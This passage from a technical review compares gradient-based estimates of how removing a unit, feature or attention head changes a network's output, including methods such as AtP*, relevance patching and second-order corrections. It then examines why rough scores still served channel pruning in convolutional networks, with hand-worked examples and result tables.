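|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 | 92%, 21% | 0.94, 0.24 | 0.026, 0.329 |
| Gemma-2-2B | 91%, 22% | 0.60, 0.20 | 0.097, 0.216 |
| Gemma-2-9B | 93%, 17% | 0.57, −0.05 | 0.082, 0.196 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 97%, 35% | 0.97, 0.42 | 0.009, 0.308 |

The sign figures cover only removals with a nonzero effect, and they make the probe look worse than it is. The probe scores below the 50 per cent expected from guessing at random because it predicts no change whenever the feature is inactive at the last token, and Guo and colleagues count a prediction of zero as a wrong sign. The gradient also does better than the probe in all four models on correlation and average error, which don't depend on this rule.

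In one example, Gemma-2-9B completed a sentence about the language spoken in Turkey. Removing one feature raised the probability of "Turkish" from 0.349 to 0.403. The measured change was 0.201 standard deviations, and the gradient predicted 0.224. Removing another feature changed the model's internal state four times as much but changed the answer by only 0.015, close to the predicted 0.012.

Guo and colleagues chose these features using a statistical test of whether their activity is related to the answer, so the figures may not hold for features in general. Accurate estimates for single features also don't guarantee accurate estimates for groups. On a prompt about Italy, the summed predictions for two sets of ten features were +0.176 and +0.316, but removing the sets changed the output by −0.142 and −0.066.

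### Why the figures differ

The kind of unit accounts for part of the difference. Arora, Acharya and colleagues (2026), in *Matryoshka Attribution*, trained a mask to rank the components of four language models and compared its ranking with those from other methods. The rankings from weak gradient methods differed from the mask's for feed-forward blocks but not for attention heads. Patching each component individually gave a ranking close to the mask's, so the differences probably come from errors in the gradient estimates. This matches the pattern in *RelP*.

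Both results are for the output of a whole feed-forward block. A single hidden unit contributes one of thousands of terms to that output, and removing it usually changes the output far less than patching the block does. The correlation of 0.195 for blocks therefore doesn't imply that the score predicts the effect of removing hidden units equally poorly.

A second experiment by Guo and colleagues shows most clearly how the size of the change matters. They added or subtracted varying amounts of a feature at the last token and counted how often the gradient picked out the feature with the largest measured response, across 28 combinations of model and task with at least two candidate features. It did so in all 28 combinations when the change was one standard deviation of the feature's strength, and in 17 when the change was ten standard deviations. For changes of one, two and five times the feature's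 maximum activation, it did so in 16, 10 and 5 combinations, compared with about 3 for random choice. Removing a feature changes it by at most its maximum activation at any token, so a score for removal does not have to predict the effects of changes larger than that.

The reference value determines how much each unit's activation changes. If a unit's activation is 10 on the first prompt and 9 on the second, patching changes it by 1 and zeroing changes it by 10. If the curvature is the same along both paths, the remainder is 100 times as large for zeroing, and 10 times as large relative to the estimate. But if the activation is 0 on the first prompt and 10 on the second, the score for zeroing is exact because zeroing changes nothing, while patching changes the activation by 10. How well the score agrees with patching is therefore weak evidence of how well it agrees with zeroing.

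The score's accuracy also depends on the task and on how the prompt is altered. Zhang and Wang measured the average error on the five components with the largest effects, as a share of the range of measured effects. For identifying indirect objects, the error was between 15 and 22 per cent in all five models tested. For recalling facts, it was between 42 and 69 per cent, also in five models. Both tasks used the log-probability of the correct token as the output, but the altered prompt had a swapped name in the first task and a random token in the second. Random tokens don't explain the whole gap, because a task about comparing numbers also used them and had errors between 7 and 44 per cent.

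The score can be useless if it is computed for an unsuitable output. One example is KL divergence from the original model's predictions, which is zero for the intact model and can't be negative. The intact model is therefore at a minimum, where, as Syed and colleagues point out, the gradient is zero. Every unit then gets a score of zero, however much its removal changes the predictions.

The same estimates can look good or bad depending on the statistic. For Gemma-2-9B, the gradient gave the right sign for 93 per cent of removals, but the linear correlation was only 0.57. Zhang and Wang also computed Kendall's coefficient, the share of pairs that two rankings put in the same order minus the share they put in opposite orders. It ranged from 0.35 to 0.72. The highest value was for factual recall in Gemma-2-2B, but the error on the five largest effects there was 52 per cent of the range.

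## Why the score misjudges a single removal, and what corrects it

The Taylor score is exact if the output changes at a constant rate as the unit's activation falls to zero. In trained networks the rate varies for several reasons, most of which can be shown in examples small enough to work out by hand. The examples below use an output rather than a loss, so the score estimates how far the output falls when the unit is removed.

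### Crossing a kink

Suppose a unit with activation $h$ feeds a later unit whose output is $\mathrm{ReLU}(h-1)$. At $h = 3$ the output is 2 and the slope is 1, so the score is 3. Removing the first unit sets $h$ to 0, which lowers the output by only 2. The score is too high because the output stays at 0 once $h$ falls below 1, while the tangent from $h = 3$ continues down to −1 at $h = 0$.

The opposite case, where the score is 0 for a unit whose removal changes the output, is worse. If the output is $\mathrm{ReLU}(1-h)$ and $h = 2$, the output and its slope are both 0, so the score is 0. Removing the unit sets $h$ to 0 and raises the output to 1, because $h$ was keeping the ReLU's input negative. A pruning method that deletes the lowest-scoring units first would start with this one.

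These examples bear on the 2016 remark by Molchanov and colleagues that the ReLU tends to keep the second-order term small. Here the second derivative is zero wherever it exists, so the second-order term is not just small but absent. The remainder is still 1 in both cases. For a piecewise linear output, it is

$$R = \sum_k c_k\,J_k,$$

where $c_k$ is the activation at which the path to zero crosses kink $k$, and $J_k$ is the slope just above the kink minus the slope just below it. Both examples have one kink, at 1, where the slope increases by 1.

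The remark is correct about the second-order term but doesn't justify neglecting the remainder. Removal is a long step, and it can cross kinks that don't affect the derivatives at the starting point. A kink near the current activation causes the most error, because the tangent then has the wrong slope for almost the whole path. In a large network the path may cross thousands of small kinks, which together bend the output much as ordinary curvature would.

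### Saturated attention

An attention head gives each token a weighted average of information from that token and those before it. To find the weights, it takes the dot product of the current token's query vector with each token's key vector and applies a softmax. With only two tokens, the weight on the first is $\sigma(z)$, where $\sigma$ is the logistic function and $z$ is the first dot product minus the second.

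At $z = 6$ the weight is 0.9975 and the slope is 0.0025. Setting the query to zero makes both dot products zero, so the weight falls to 0.5. The Taylor score for the query is $6 \times 0.0025 = 0.015$, but the weight actually falls by 0.4975, about 34 times as much. A confident classifier's loss is flat in the same way, and differentiating the logit instead of the loss solves the problem there, but it doesn't help with a softmax inside the network.

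Kramár and colleagues found this error in the language model Pythia-12B. They compared a prompt about Barcelona and Spain with one about Beijing and China, and ranked queries, keys and other parts of attention heads by measured and estimated effect. Many queries and keys had large measured effects but low estimates, and replacing them often changed the attention weights a lot.

The improved method, AtP\*, computes the new attention weights exactly and multiplies their change by the gradient at those weights. It uses a linear estimate only for the part of the network after the softmax. In the example above, this gives the correct 0.4975.

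Correcting the scores of all queries and keys takes less computation than two forward passes. Replacing one key changes only one dot product for each query, and the other attention weights keep their proportions to one another, so the number of operations grows with the square of the text's length rather than its cube. In the city example, this correction accounted for most of the improvement in the ranking of attention components. It applies only to queries and keys, so if a hidden unit matters because it redirects a later head's attention, its score still depends on the ordinary gradient through the softmax.

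### Paths that cancel

A unit can affect the output both directly and through later layers. When these effects oppose each other, a small error in estimating one can become a large error in the total. Suppose that removing a unit lowers the output by 10 along the direct path, and that the resulting change in a later layer raises it by 9. The true fall is 1. If the gradient overestimates the second effect by 10 per cent, as 9.9, the score is 0.1, a tenth of the true fall.

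Kramár and colleagues address this with GradDrop, the other part of AtP\*. It repeats the backward pass once per layer, each time blocking the gradient through that layer, and averages the absolute values of the resulting estimates. In a model with 24 layers, blocking the unit's own layer gives an estimate of 0, so GradDrop divides by 23 instead of 24. Blocking the layer that reacts gives 10, and blocking any of the other 22 gives 0.1. The average is $(10 + 22 \times 0.1)/23 = 0.53$, which is still only about half the true effect but large enough for a researcher to notice the unit. GradDrop doesn't give the direction of the effect, so it is better suited to choosing which units to measure than to predicting what removal will do.

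The method takes one extra backward pass per layer, or about half that many if it reuses intermediate results. On the city prompts, it greatly improved the ranks of the three hidden units that the plain estimate had most seriously missed. Two of them had direct effects 5.35 and 12.2 times as large as their total effects, as we would expect from cancellation. The third had no direct effect, so any cancellation must have been between indirect paths.

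Cancellation usually depends on the particular prompts, and GradDrop helped less when Kramár and colleagues averaged over many prompts. They recommend the full AtP\* for a single pair of prompts, and the plain gradient estimate for hidden units over a whole data set. Pruning is closer to the data-set case. Their tests replaced activations with ones from another input, and they only conjecture that the corrections would work as well when the replacement value is zero.

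### Normalising a whole vector

Transformers repeatedly divide the residual stream by a measure of its size. For example, the vector $n = (3, 4)$ has length 5, so if the output is the first coordinate after division, it equals $3/5 = 0.6$. The gradients of this output with respect to the two coordinates are 0.128 and −0.096. Multiplying each by its activation gives 0.384 and −0.384, which sum to zero.

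This happens for every vector, because doubling all the coordinates leaves the normalised vector unchanged. If $f(\alpha n) = f(n)$ for every positive $\alpha$, then

$$\sum_i n_i\,\frac{\partial f}{\partial n_i} = 0.$$

A score for the whole vector is therefore zero, although setting the vector to zero lowers the output from 0.6 to 0 (a small constant in the divisor prevents division by zero). A gate in front of batch normalisation has a zero derivative for the same reason. The scores for single coordinates are more useful. Removing the first coordinate lowers the output by 0.6 and removing the second raises it by 0.4, while the estimated size of each change is 0.384. A single hidden unit usually contributes little to the residual stream's length, so the problem mainly affects scores for the whole stream or for an early block that makes up much of it.

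One remedy is to treat the divisor as a constant during the backward pass. The scores become 0.6 and 0, which sum to the correct value for removing the whole vector. But the second coordinate affects the output only through the divisor, so its score of 0 is wrong. In a geometric analysis, Kramár and colleagues show that treating the divisor as constant is exact if the replacement vector has the same length as the original. It also usually gives smaller errors than the ordinary gradient if the two vectors are more than 60 degrees apart. The ordinary gradient is generally better for replacements close to the original. They did not test these results on a language model.

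### Changing the backward pass

Rezaei Jafari and colleagues did test it, as one of several changes to the backward pass in their method, relevance patching (RelP). They took the changes from layer-wise relevance propagation, an older technique for tracing a network's output back to its inputs. The forward pass stays the same, and the backward pass follows these rules:

- At a normalisation step, treat the divisor as a constant.
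- At an activation function $\phi(z)$, replace the slope $\phi'(z)$ with the ratio $\phi(z)/z$.
- At a product of two factors, as in a gated feed-forward block, halve the gradient.
- At a linear step, use the ordinary gradient.

The second rule replaces the tangent with a straight line from the current point to the origin. At $z = -1$, the SiLU function is −0.269, so setting $z$ to zero raises the output by 0.269. The tangent gives a rise of only 0.072, while the line to the origin gives the exact rise.

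The third rule halves the gradient through a product to prevent double counting. If two factors are both 3 and removing a component sets both to zero, their product falls by 9. The ordinary gradient gives 18 because it adds the effects of changing each factor separately, so halving it gives the correct 9. However, if the component affects only one factor, the ordinary gradient already gives 9, and the rule incorrectly reduces it to 4.5.

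The three changed rules are exact when the whole input to a step goes to zero, so they should suit a large component, such as an early feed-forward block, better than a single hidden unit. They don't help with the two ReLU examples. In the first, the later unit receives $z = 3 - 1 = 2$, the ratio is 1, and the score is still 3. In the second, the ratio and the score are both 0.

The results are consistent with this. RelP agreed better with the measured effects of patching than the ordinary gradient did for feed-forward outputs and the residual stream in all eight models. The gains for attention outputs were mostly small, and in GPT-2 small the correlation fell slightly. Rezaei Jafari and colleagues used no special rule for attention, so a saturated softmax causes the same error as before. A known rule treats the attention weights as constants, but it gives a unit no credit for redirecting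 attention.

RelP takes no more passes than the ordinary estimate, but someone has to choose suitable rules for each type of network.

The evidence is weaker for smaller units. *Distributed Sparse Interventions in Language Models* uses similar rules to choose single coordinates of attention-head outputs, which it changes to make a model perform a task, such as translating from English to French. In Llama 3.2, even some of the 16 coordinates with the largest predicted gains lowered the logit of the correct word. When the chosen sets were not refined further, the modified gradient gave higher accuracy than the ordinary one in 7 of 12 comparisons, averaging 0.76 against 0.72. These experiments added to the activations of many coordinates at once, so they provide little evidence about single removals.

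### Averaging the gradient along the path

The total change in a function is the integral of its slope. For a unit going from its activation $h$ to zero, this means that

$$L(h) - L(0) = h\int_0^1 L'(th)\,dt.$$

The Taylor score uses the slope at $t = 1$ for the whole integral. Integrated gradients, applied to one unit, averages the slope over several points on the path. In the first ReLU example, the slope is 1 for two thirds of the path and 0 for the rest, so the average gives $3 \times 2/3 = 2$, which is the exact fall. In the second, the slope is 0 for half of the path and −1 for the other half, which correctly gives a rise of 1.

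Averaging the gradient separately for each unit takes a lot of computation. If each unit follows its own path while the others keep their activations, ten points require ten forward and ten backward passes per unit. Removing the unit and running the network gives the exact effect in one forward pass, so the averaging has no practical advantage over direct measurement.

Lowering all the activations to zero together saves computation, because the same ten forward and ten backward passes score every unit. But the resulting scores don't measure the effect of removing one unit alone. Suppose the output is the product of two activations, both equal to 3. Removing either one lowers the output by 9. When both fall to zero together, the averaged gradient gives each a score of 4.5. These scores add up to the 9 lost by removing both, but each is half the drop from removing one alone.

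Conductance is a related method in which the network's input moves from a reference input to the actual one. It adds up the effect on the output of each small change in a unit's activation:

$$\text{conductance}_j = \int_0^1 \frac{\partial L}{\partial h_j}\,\frac{dh_j}{dt}\,dt.$$

The conductances of all units in a layer that carries the whole signal add up to the change in output between the two inputs. Conductance therefore divides credit among the units, and it matches the effect of removing one only when the units don't interact. If the output is the product of two activations that rise together from 0 to 3, each gets a conductance of 4.5, but setting either to 0 lowers the output by 9.

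Two comparisons suggest that RelP's rules select mostly the same important units as averaged gradients. Rezaei Jafari and colleagues looked for the sparse-autoencoder features that make verbs agree with their subjects in Pythia-70M. They kept the highest-scoring features, set the rest to their averages, and measured how much of the model's preference for the correct verb remained. RelP's selection preserved about as much of that preference as a selection based on integrated gradients with ten steps. When they selected hidden units instead of features, RelP did better than integrated gradients.

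Yao, Boguraev and colleagues (2026), in *The Emergence and Sparsification of a Syntactic Circuit*, studied the same kind of agreement in the hidden units of Pythia-1B. Their score is activation times gradient with a modified backward pass, so it is close to the Taylor score. Its top 50 units included 44 of the top 50 found by integrated gradients with eight steps. Replacing the zero reference value with the activation from a sentence with the other grammatical number did not change the order of the top 50.

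The ranking is less stable further down the list. Yao and colleagues normally block the gradient through other feed-forward blocks. Allowing it through changed 8 of the top 50 units but 668 of the top 1,024. They tested the selected units by intervening on sets of them, which confirmed that the sets matter but did not confirm that each unit's score is accurate.

### Adding the second-order term

Zhang and Wang instead extend the Taylor series by one term. Let $\delta$ be the change in a component's activations, which is minus the activations for removal to zero, and let $H$ be the matrix of second derivatives of the output with respect to them. The error of the first-order estimate is

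$$\text{true change} - \nabla L\cdot\delta = \tfrac{1}{2}\,\delta^{\mathsf T}H\delta + \Phi, \qquad |\Phi| \le \frac{L_3\,\|\delta\|^3}{6},$$

where $L_3$ limits how fast $H$ can change along the path. The first term on the right is the correction. Computing it doesn't require the whole matrix. One runs a backward pass to get the gradient, takes its dot product with $\delta$, and differentiates that number with a second backward pass. The result is the Hessian-vector product $H\delta$, and another dot product with $\delta$ gives the curvature along the path. In Zhang and Wang's tests, the corrected estimate took 2.8 to 2.9 times as long as the plain one.

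In the attention example, the first-order estimate is 0.015 and the correction adds 0.044, for a total of 0.059. That is still far below the true 0.498, because the curvature also changes along the path. Zhang and Wang therefore divide the path into $K$ steps and compute a new gradient and correction at the start of each. This reduces the error bound by a factor of $K^2$. With five steps, the estimate in the example is 0.488.

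The table shows each method's estimate of how much the output falls in each of the four examples above. A negative number means an estimated rise.

| Method | $\mathrm{ReLU}(h-1)$ at 3 | $\mathrm{ReLU}(1-h)$ at 2 | Saturated attention | Normalised vector |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Measured fall | 2 | −1 | 0.498 | 0.6 |
| Taylor score | 3 | 0 | 0.015 | 0 |
| AtP\* with recomputed softmax | 3 | 0 | 0.498 | 0 |
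| RelP's rules | 3 | 0 | 0.015 | 0.6 |
| One second-order step | 3 | 0 | 0.059 | 0 |
| Five second-order steps | 2.4 | −0.8 | 0.488 | 0 |
| Gradient averaged over ten points | 2.1 | −1 | 0.498 | 0 |

No method handles all four cases. For the ReLU examples, a single second-order step changes nothing, and five steps help only because they compute the slope at more points. Zhang and Wang assume a smooth function, which is true of the GELU and SiLU used in most language models but not of ReLU. Even the averaged gradient fails for the normalised vector, because the output stays constant until the vector is almost zero and then drops abruptly.

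### How much the correction helps

Zhang and Wang tested the corrections on attention heads by inserting activations from an altered prompt. The table gives the average error on the five heads with the largest measured effects, as a percentage of the range of measured effects.

| Model and task | First-order | One second-order step | Five steps | Averaged gradient, ten points |
|---|---|---|---|---|
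| GPT-2, indirect objects | 18.07 | 12.00 | 2.97 | 3.30 |
| Qwen2.5-1.5B, indirect objects | 14.80 | 5.69 | 2.94 | 3.16 |
| Llama-3.1-8B, indirect objects | 19.78 | 8.42 | 3.54 | not run |
| Pythia-410M, indirect objects | 22.34 | 47.48 | 18.03 | 17.26 |
| GPT-2, comparing numbers | 44.06 | 33.80 | 23.33 | 32.98 |
| Gemma-2-2B, facts | 51.71 | 43.16 | 40.66 | 40.57 |
| Pythia-410M, facts | 68.65 | 65.58 | 64.41 | 63.91 |
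| Llama-3.1-8B, facts | 53.19 | 50.50 | 48.69 | not run |

On the indirect-object task, five second-order steps remove more than four fifths of the error in three of the four models. In Pythia-410M, a single step more than doubles the error, because the altered prompt changes the activations so much that the second-order term overshoots. With five steps, the error is only slightly below the first-order error. Five second-order steps take the same number of backward passes as ten gradient points. The two methods were statistically tied on seven of nine tasks, and the second-order method was better on the other two.

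On factual recall, neither method helps much, and curvature is probably not the reason. With enough points, the averaged gradient must converge to the measured effect. For Gemma-2-2B, the two methods' errors are within 0.1 percentage points of each other, which suggests that both methods have nearly converged, but both errors are still about 40 per cent. In Pythia-410M's indirect-object task, using 35 points instead of 10 raised the error from 17.26 to 18.47 per cent. Either the output changes abruptly in a short part of the path that both methods miss, or the calculation and the measurement don't refer to exactly the same change. Zhang and Wang treat the averaged gradient as the limit of achievable accuracy, but that doesn't explain why the limit is so far from the measurement. The small reduction in error on Llama-3.1-8B, from 53.19 to 48.69 per cent, is therefore only weak evidence that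 second-order terms are unimportant for recalling facts.

Better estimates improve the selection of heads more than the overall ranking. One step hardly changed Kendall's coefficient. But when GPT-2 compared numbers, the estimate found 83.2 per cent of the five most important heads with five steps, up from 70.1 per cent. One step also raised GPT-2's repeated-token head, which the first-order estimate had missed, to rank 12, closer to its true rank of 7.

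Some of the tests used zero as the reference value, as the Taylor score does. For attention heads in GPT-2, one correction reduced the median error of the first-order estimate from 13.2 to 2.2 per cent. The error fell from 19.2 to 4.1 per cent in Gemma-2-2B and from 9.4 to 4.7 per cent in Pythia-410M. These medians include many heads with small effects, so they are not comparable with the errors in the table.

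For hidden units, it matters more where one takes the gradient than whether one adds a correction:

| Units | First-order median error | After one second-order step |
|---|---|---|
| Pythia-410M, before the nonlinearity | 35.2% | 11.7% |
| Pythia-410M, after the nonlinearity | 4.3% | 4.0% |
| Pythia-2.8B, before the nonlinearity | 35.4% | 15.6% |
| Pythia-2.8B, after the nonlinearity | 6.2% | 6.1% |

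The second-order correction reduces the median error by only 2 to 7 per cent when the score uses the activation after the nonlinearity. The reduction is much larger before the nonlinearity, but the corrected estimate there is still worse than an uncorrected score taken after the nonlinearity. The pruning scores described earlier already use the activation after the nonlinearity, so the correction would improve a typical unit's estimate very little. However, the medians don't rule out large errors for a few important units.

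### Finding unreliable scores, and the cost of correcting them

Zhang and Wang also propose a reliability score, the size of the second-order correction relative to the first-order estimate:

$$\tilde R = \frac{|\delta^{\mathsf T}H\delta|}{2\,|\nabla L\cdot\delta|}.$$

A value near 0 suggests that the estimate is accurate, and a value near 1 means that the correction is about as large as the estimate. In the attention example the value is about 3, a clear sign that the estimate may be wrong. In the first ReLU example it is 0 even though the estimate is 50 per cent too high, and in the second it is undefined.

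In Pythia-410M, the score had a rank correlation of 0.48 with the actual relative error. A threshold of 0.3 caught 89 per cent of the estimates that were off by more than half, but it flagged 40 per cent of all components, and only 36 per cent of those had errors that large. The score identified unreliable estimates much better when the quarter of components with the smallest effects was excluded.

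Zhang and Wang suggest computing this reliability score for every component and correcting only those above a threshold. They report that on one GPT-2 task this gave 97 per cent of the full improvement with 28 per cent of the computation. But the score's numerator already contains the correction, so anyone who has computed the score can add the correction with no extra computation. The score is more useful for deciding which components to measure by actual removal.

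The compute needed for the correction is also somewhat unclear. Zhang and Wang count two backward passes per head in one place and two for all heads together in another, but these are different calculations. Correcting the score for removing one head alone requires multiplying $H$ by a vector that changes only that head. This takes at least one backward pass per head, whereas measuring the effect directly takes one forward pass per head.

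Processing all heads together is much faster, but it includes interactions between heads in each estimate. In the earlier example of a product of two activations, the first-order estimate of 9 for each removal is exact. The joint calculation subtracts half of the interaction from each and gives 4.5. Zhang and Wang make the same objection to integrated gradients that move all components together. For Llama-3.1-8B, they estimate that separate averaged gradients at ten points would take about 25 GPU-days per task. At two passes per head instead of ten, one second-order step would take about five GPU-days, but they report 2.4 to 28.7 hours for models of this size, so they may have used the joint calculation there.

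### Local rules or the curvature of the whole network

Zhang and Wang argue that most of the error comes from how the rest of the network responds to a change, so corrections based on the component's own nonlinearity are inherently incomplete. They found that the curvature of the whole network's output was 2 to 66 times as large as the curvature of the component's activation function, and that the correlation between the two was 0.04. Using the activation function's curvature as the correction gave errors above 750 per cent.

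This comparison is less telling than it seems. If a unit's activation is $h = \phi(z)$, the chain rule gives

$$\frac{d^2L}{dz^2} = \phi'(z)^2\,\frac{d^2L}{dh^2} + \phi''(z)\,\frac{dL}{dh}.$$

The local term is $\phi''(z)$ multiplied by the gradient $dL/dh$, which varies greatly between units. Zhang and Wang's test, as they describe it, uses $\phi''(z)$ without the gradient, so its correction would probably be poor even if the local term caused all of the error.

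Their own results for hidden units suggest the opposite. Replacing a unit's value before the nonlinearity has the same effect on the network as replacing the resulting value after it. Yet in Pythia-410M the median error is 35.2 per cent before the nonlinearity and 4.3 per cent after it. Unless the two samples of units differed in some important way, this difference comes from the unit's own nonlinearity. The effect of attention outputs passes through no nonlinearity until later layers, so for them the curvature must come from the rest of the network.

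Zhang and Wang also report that one second-order step reduced the error on attention heads by 77 per cent, while AtP\* reduced it by only 34 per cent. This is weak evidence about AtP\* itself, because they rebuilt the method from its description and their version differs from the original. Their GradDrop suppresses gradients at components whose activation region changes, and they list the whole method as needing a single pass. The original GradDrop blocks one layer at a time and needs a backward pass for each. The original's softmax correction also applies to queries and keys, whereas their test was on head outputs.

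The comparison omits RelP because RelP scores components at a different level of detail. Each RelP rule applies to a single step of the network in isolation, so in that sense the method is local. But RelP uses these rules at every step between the component and the output, so it also changes the estimate of how the rest of the network responds. Rezaei Jafari and colleagues report large gains from such rules.

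The two studies overlap most closely in testing the outputs of whole feed-forward blocks in Qwen models. The second-order step reduced the median error from 45.6 to 15.7 per cent in Qwen2.5-1.5B, while RelP raised the linear correlation from 0.717 to 0.981 in Qwen2-0.5B. The models and statistics differ, and neither study ran both methods on the same components. It is therefore still unclear whether second-order terms correct errors that RelP's rules leave, or whether the rules achieve most of the same improvement with a single backward pass.

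## Why rough scores still served pruning

The corrections described above make the estimate for removing a single unit more accurate. Pruning removes hundreds or thousands of units, and the effect of removing them together may not equal the sum of their separate effects, even if each of those effects is known exactly.

### Exact scores that do not add up

Suppose two units with activations $h_1 = h_2 = 1$ feed the output $\min(1, h_1+h_2)$. The sum is 2, so the output is capped at 1, and small changes to either activation don't affect it. Each unit therefore scores 0. Both scores are exact, because removing either unit alone leaves the output at 1. But removing both lowers it to 0, so a method that deleted every unit with a score of 0 in one step would lose the entire output.

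Scores can also overstate the damage from pruning. At the same activations, $\mathrm{ReLU}(h_1+h_2-1)$ equals 1 and has a slope of 1 in each activation, so each unit scores 1. Each score is again exact for removing one unit, since the output then falls to 0. But removing both still lowers the output by only 1, although the scores add up to 2, because neither unit has any effect without the other. Under the minimum, by contrast, either unit can replace the other.

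The second-order expansion shows what is missing. Removing a set $S$ of units changes the loss by

$$-\sum_{i\in S} h_i\frac{\partial L}{\partial h_i} + \frac{1}{2}\sum_{i\in S} h_i^2\frac{\partial^2 L}{\partial h_i^2} + \sum_{\substack{i<j\\ i,j\in S}} h_i h_j\frac{\partial^2 L}{\partial h_i\,\partial h_j} + \dots$$

The last sum contains the cross terms, one for each pair of removed units. Single-unit scores don't include them, and neither does the oracle, because it measures each unit with all the others in place. The 4,224 channels in VGG-16 form about 8.9 million pairs. In the two examples above, even the cross term at the starting point is zero, because the output is piecewise linear and the interaction comes entirely from the kink.

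In 2016 Molchanov and colleagues acknowledged that their derivation treats parameters as independent, and defended this by pointing out that every gradient step in training relies on the same assumption. The comparison is weak because a training step is small. Halving the step halves the first-order change but cuts the cross terms to a quarter. Removal sets each activation to zero, so the cross terms enter at full size. The sign reversals that Mishra found for groups of 100 hidden units show how large these terms can be.

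### The bottom of the ranking

For pruning, only the lower end of the ranking has to be right, as the example with ten invented units showed, and the estimates are likely to be better there. In the 2016 bird classifier, most of the lowest-scoring tenth of channels were weakly active. The cross term between two units contains the product of their activations, so it shrinks as fast as the second-order terms when the activations get smaller. Other things being equal, weakly active channels should therefore have the smallest relative errors and interact least with each other.

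This argument doesn't cover units that score low because their gradient is zero, such as the two under the minimum. It also applies only to the start of pruning. The smaller of the two VGG-16 networks for ImageNet kept 52 per cent of its channels, so a single ranking would have had to be right about the middle-ranked channels as well as the lowest.

### Scoring again after each deletion

Recomputing the scores after each deletion avoids relying on the middle of an old ranking and catches many interactions. Suppose the two activations under the minimum are 0.9 instead of 1. Both units score 0, and removing one lowers the output from 1 to 0.9. The output now depends entirely on the remaining unit, so its score rises to 0.9, exactly the amount the output would fall if it were removed too. Under the ReLU, removing one unit lowers the other's score from 0.9 to 0, and the other can then be removed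 without changing the output.

In 2019 Molchanov and colleagues tested this on ResNet-18 without fine-tuning. They removed 100 channels at a time and either recomputed the ranking after each round or kept the original one. The fixed rankings did clearly worse for both the Taylor score and the oracle. Since a fixed oracle has no approximation error for single removals, its worse results must come from interactions between the removed channels.

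One experiment on ResNet-101 removed 10,000 of 20,096 units, either all at once or 100 at a time. The error on ImageNet was 25.3 per cent with a single step and 24.62 per cent with gradual removal. Both versions processed 3,000 batches before the last deletion, so the gradual version did not use more data overall to compute its scores. But it trained the network between deletions, so the 0.68-point gap reflects both the updated scores and the network's gradual adaptation. A third schedule, which deleted units only while the loss stayed within a limit, also did worse than removing 100 at a time.

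Deleting the least harmful unit at each step is a greedy procedure, and it can miss the best combination even with new measurements at every step. Suppose the ReLU example had two more units, each of which lowers the output by 0.6 when removed, regardless of the others. To delete two units, a greedy method removes these two, which lowers the output by 1.2. Removing the ReLU pair would lower it by only 1, but the greedy method never tries this because removing either member of the pair alone lowers the output by 1.

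Molchanov and colleagues compared greedy removal with the best combination of deletions in a 16-filter layer. Finding the best eight filters to delete requires testing 12,870 combinations, whereas greedy removal requires 100 measurements. The two methods agreed well only when few filters were deleted. One would expect this from the cross terms, because the number of pairs grows from one with two deleted filters to 28 with eight.

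When Molchanov and colleagues pruned all the layers of this small network without fine-tuning, they removed nearly as many units with the Taylor score as with the greedy oracle before the loss reached 1. Deleting filters with small weights did no better than deleting filters at random.

A few direct measurements can improve the choice further. In the "myopic oracle" method, Persand and colleagues go through five criteria in turn, taking the channel each ranks lowest, until they have $k$ different candidates. They then measure the loss without each candidate and delete the one whose removal raises the loss least. With eight candidates and no retraining, they could remove 10 per cent of the convolution weights of ResNet-20 before accuracy on CIFAR-10 fell by five points. With the best single criteria they could remove 6 per cent, and with the Taylor score 2 per cent. The Taylor score may have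 done badly because the study used the 2016 version without rescaling between layers.

The mixture did not do best on every network. In LeNet-5, the Taylor score alone removed 33 per cent and the mixture with eight candidates removed 26 per cent, although the margins of error overlap. Increasing the number of candidates from 8 to 16 added little on most networks, so the first eight usually included a good choice already.

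### A comparison of 396 criteria

Most papers introduce a criterion together with its own pruning schedule, which makes it hard to tell which produced the result. *A Taxonomy of Channel Pruning Signals in CNNs* (Persand, Anderson and Gregg, 2019) tests 396 criteria with the same procedure. Each criterion combines four choices: whether to use weights or activations, what to compute for each value, how to combine the values into one number per channel, and how to scale that number.

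Five networks trained on CIFAR-10 were pruned one channel at a time and retrained whenever training accuracy fell below a threshold. For each kind of criterion, the table shows the largest share of convolution weights that any one criterion could remove while losing at most one point of accuracy. The last column gives the best result without retraining across all kinds of criteria.

| Network | Weights only | Activations only | With gradients | Best without retraining |
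|---|---|---|---|---|
| LeNet-5 | 76.7% | 69.9% | 88.1% | 20.0% |
| Small CIFAR-10 network | 34.6% | 38.0% | 39.5% | 22.3% |
| NIN | 37.6% | 28.0% | 51.7% | 27.1% |
| AlexNet | 85.9% | 79.5% | 90.8% | 65.4% |
| SqueezeNet | 90.9% | 91.5% | 94.6% | 69.3% |

Criteria that use gradients did best on all five networks, though sometimes by a small margin. The comparison favours them somewhat, because most of the 396 criteria use gradients, and a larger group is more likely to include a high score by luck. The best criterion was different for each network, and none of the five was a published criterion.

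Persand and colleagues rarely observed zero gradients in trained networks, so they concluded that one cannot safely drop the first-order term, despite the old argument that it vanishes at convergence. On three networks, the best-performing score added the first-order and second-order terms. On the other two, the best score summed the squared products of weight and gradient over a channel's weights, apart from constant factors and scaling.

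How the values were combined and scaled mattered a great deal. In the small CIFAR-10 network, scoring channels by the sum of squared weights allowed 34.6 per cent of the weights to be removed when the sum was divided by the number of weights in the channel, but only 20.2 per cent when it was rescaled within each layer. Plain signed sums worked poorly, probably because of the sign of the total, as in the earlier comparison of signed and absolute oracles. Persand and colleagues blame positive and negative values cancelling within a channel, but taking the absolute value of the sum allows the same cancellation and worked acceptably.

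Retraining made a larger difference than any of these choices. In LeNet-5, it raised the removable share from 20.0 to 88.1 per cent. But among criteria that ended with similar shares, those that did well without retraining needed fewer retraining steps.

### What fine-tuning repairs

The Taylor score may keep little advantage over random deletion when the network is trained between deletions. For AlexNet on ImageNet, with 100 training updates between deletions, the Taylor score beat random deletion by 1 to 10 points of accuracy at equal numbers of channels, but by only 0 to 4 points at equal computation. The Taylor score presumably deleted channels that required less computation, so its networks used more computation than randomly pruned networks with the same number of channels. Raising the number of updates from 100 to 1,000 improved both methods significantly.

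Fine-tuning can also make pruning look less harmful than it is, because the pruned network gets training that the original did not. Molchanov and colleagues report that the unpruned bird classifier's accuracy rose from 72.2 to about 75 per cent after another 128,000 updates, roughly the number a full pruning run would use at 30 updates for each of 4,224 channels. A fair comparison is therefore with the original network after equally long extra training.

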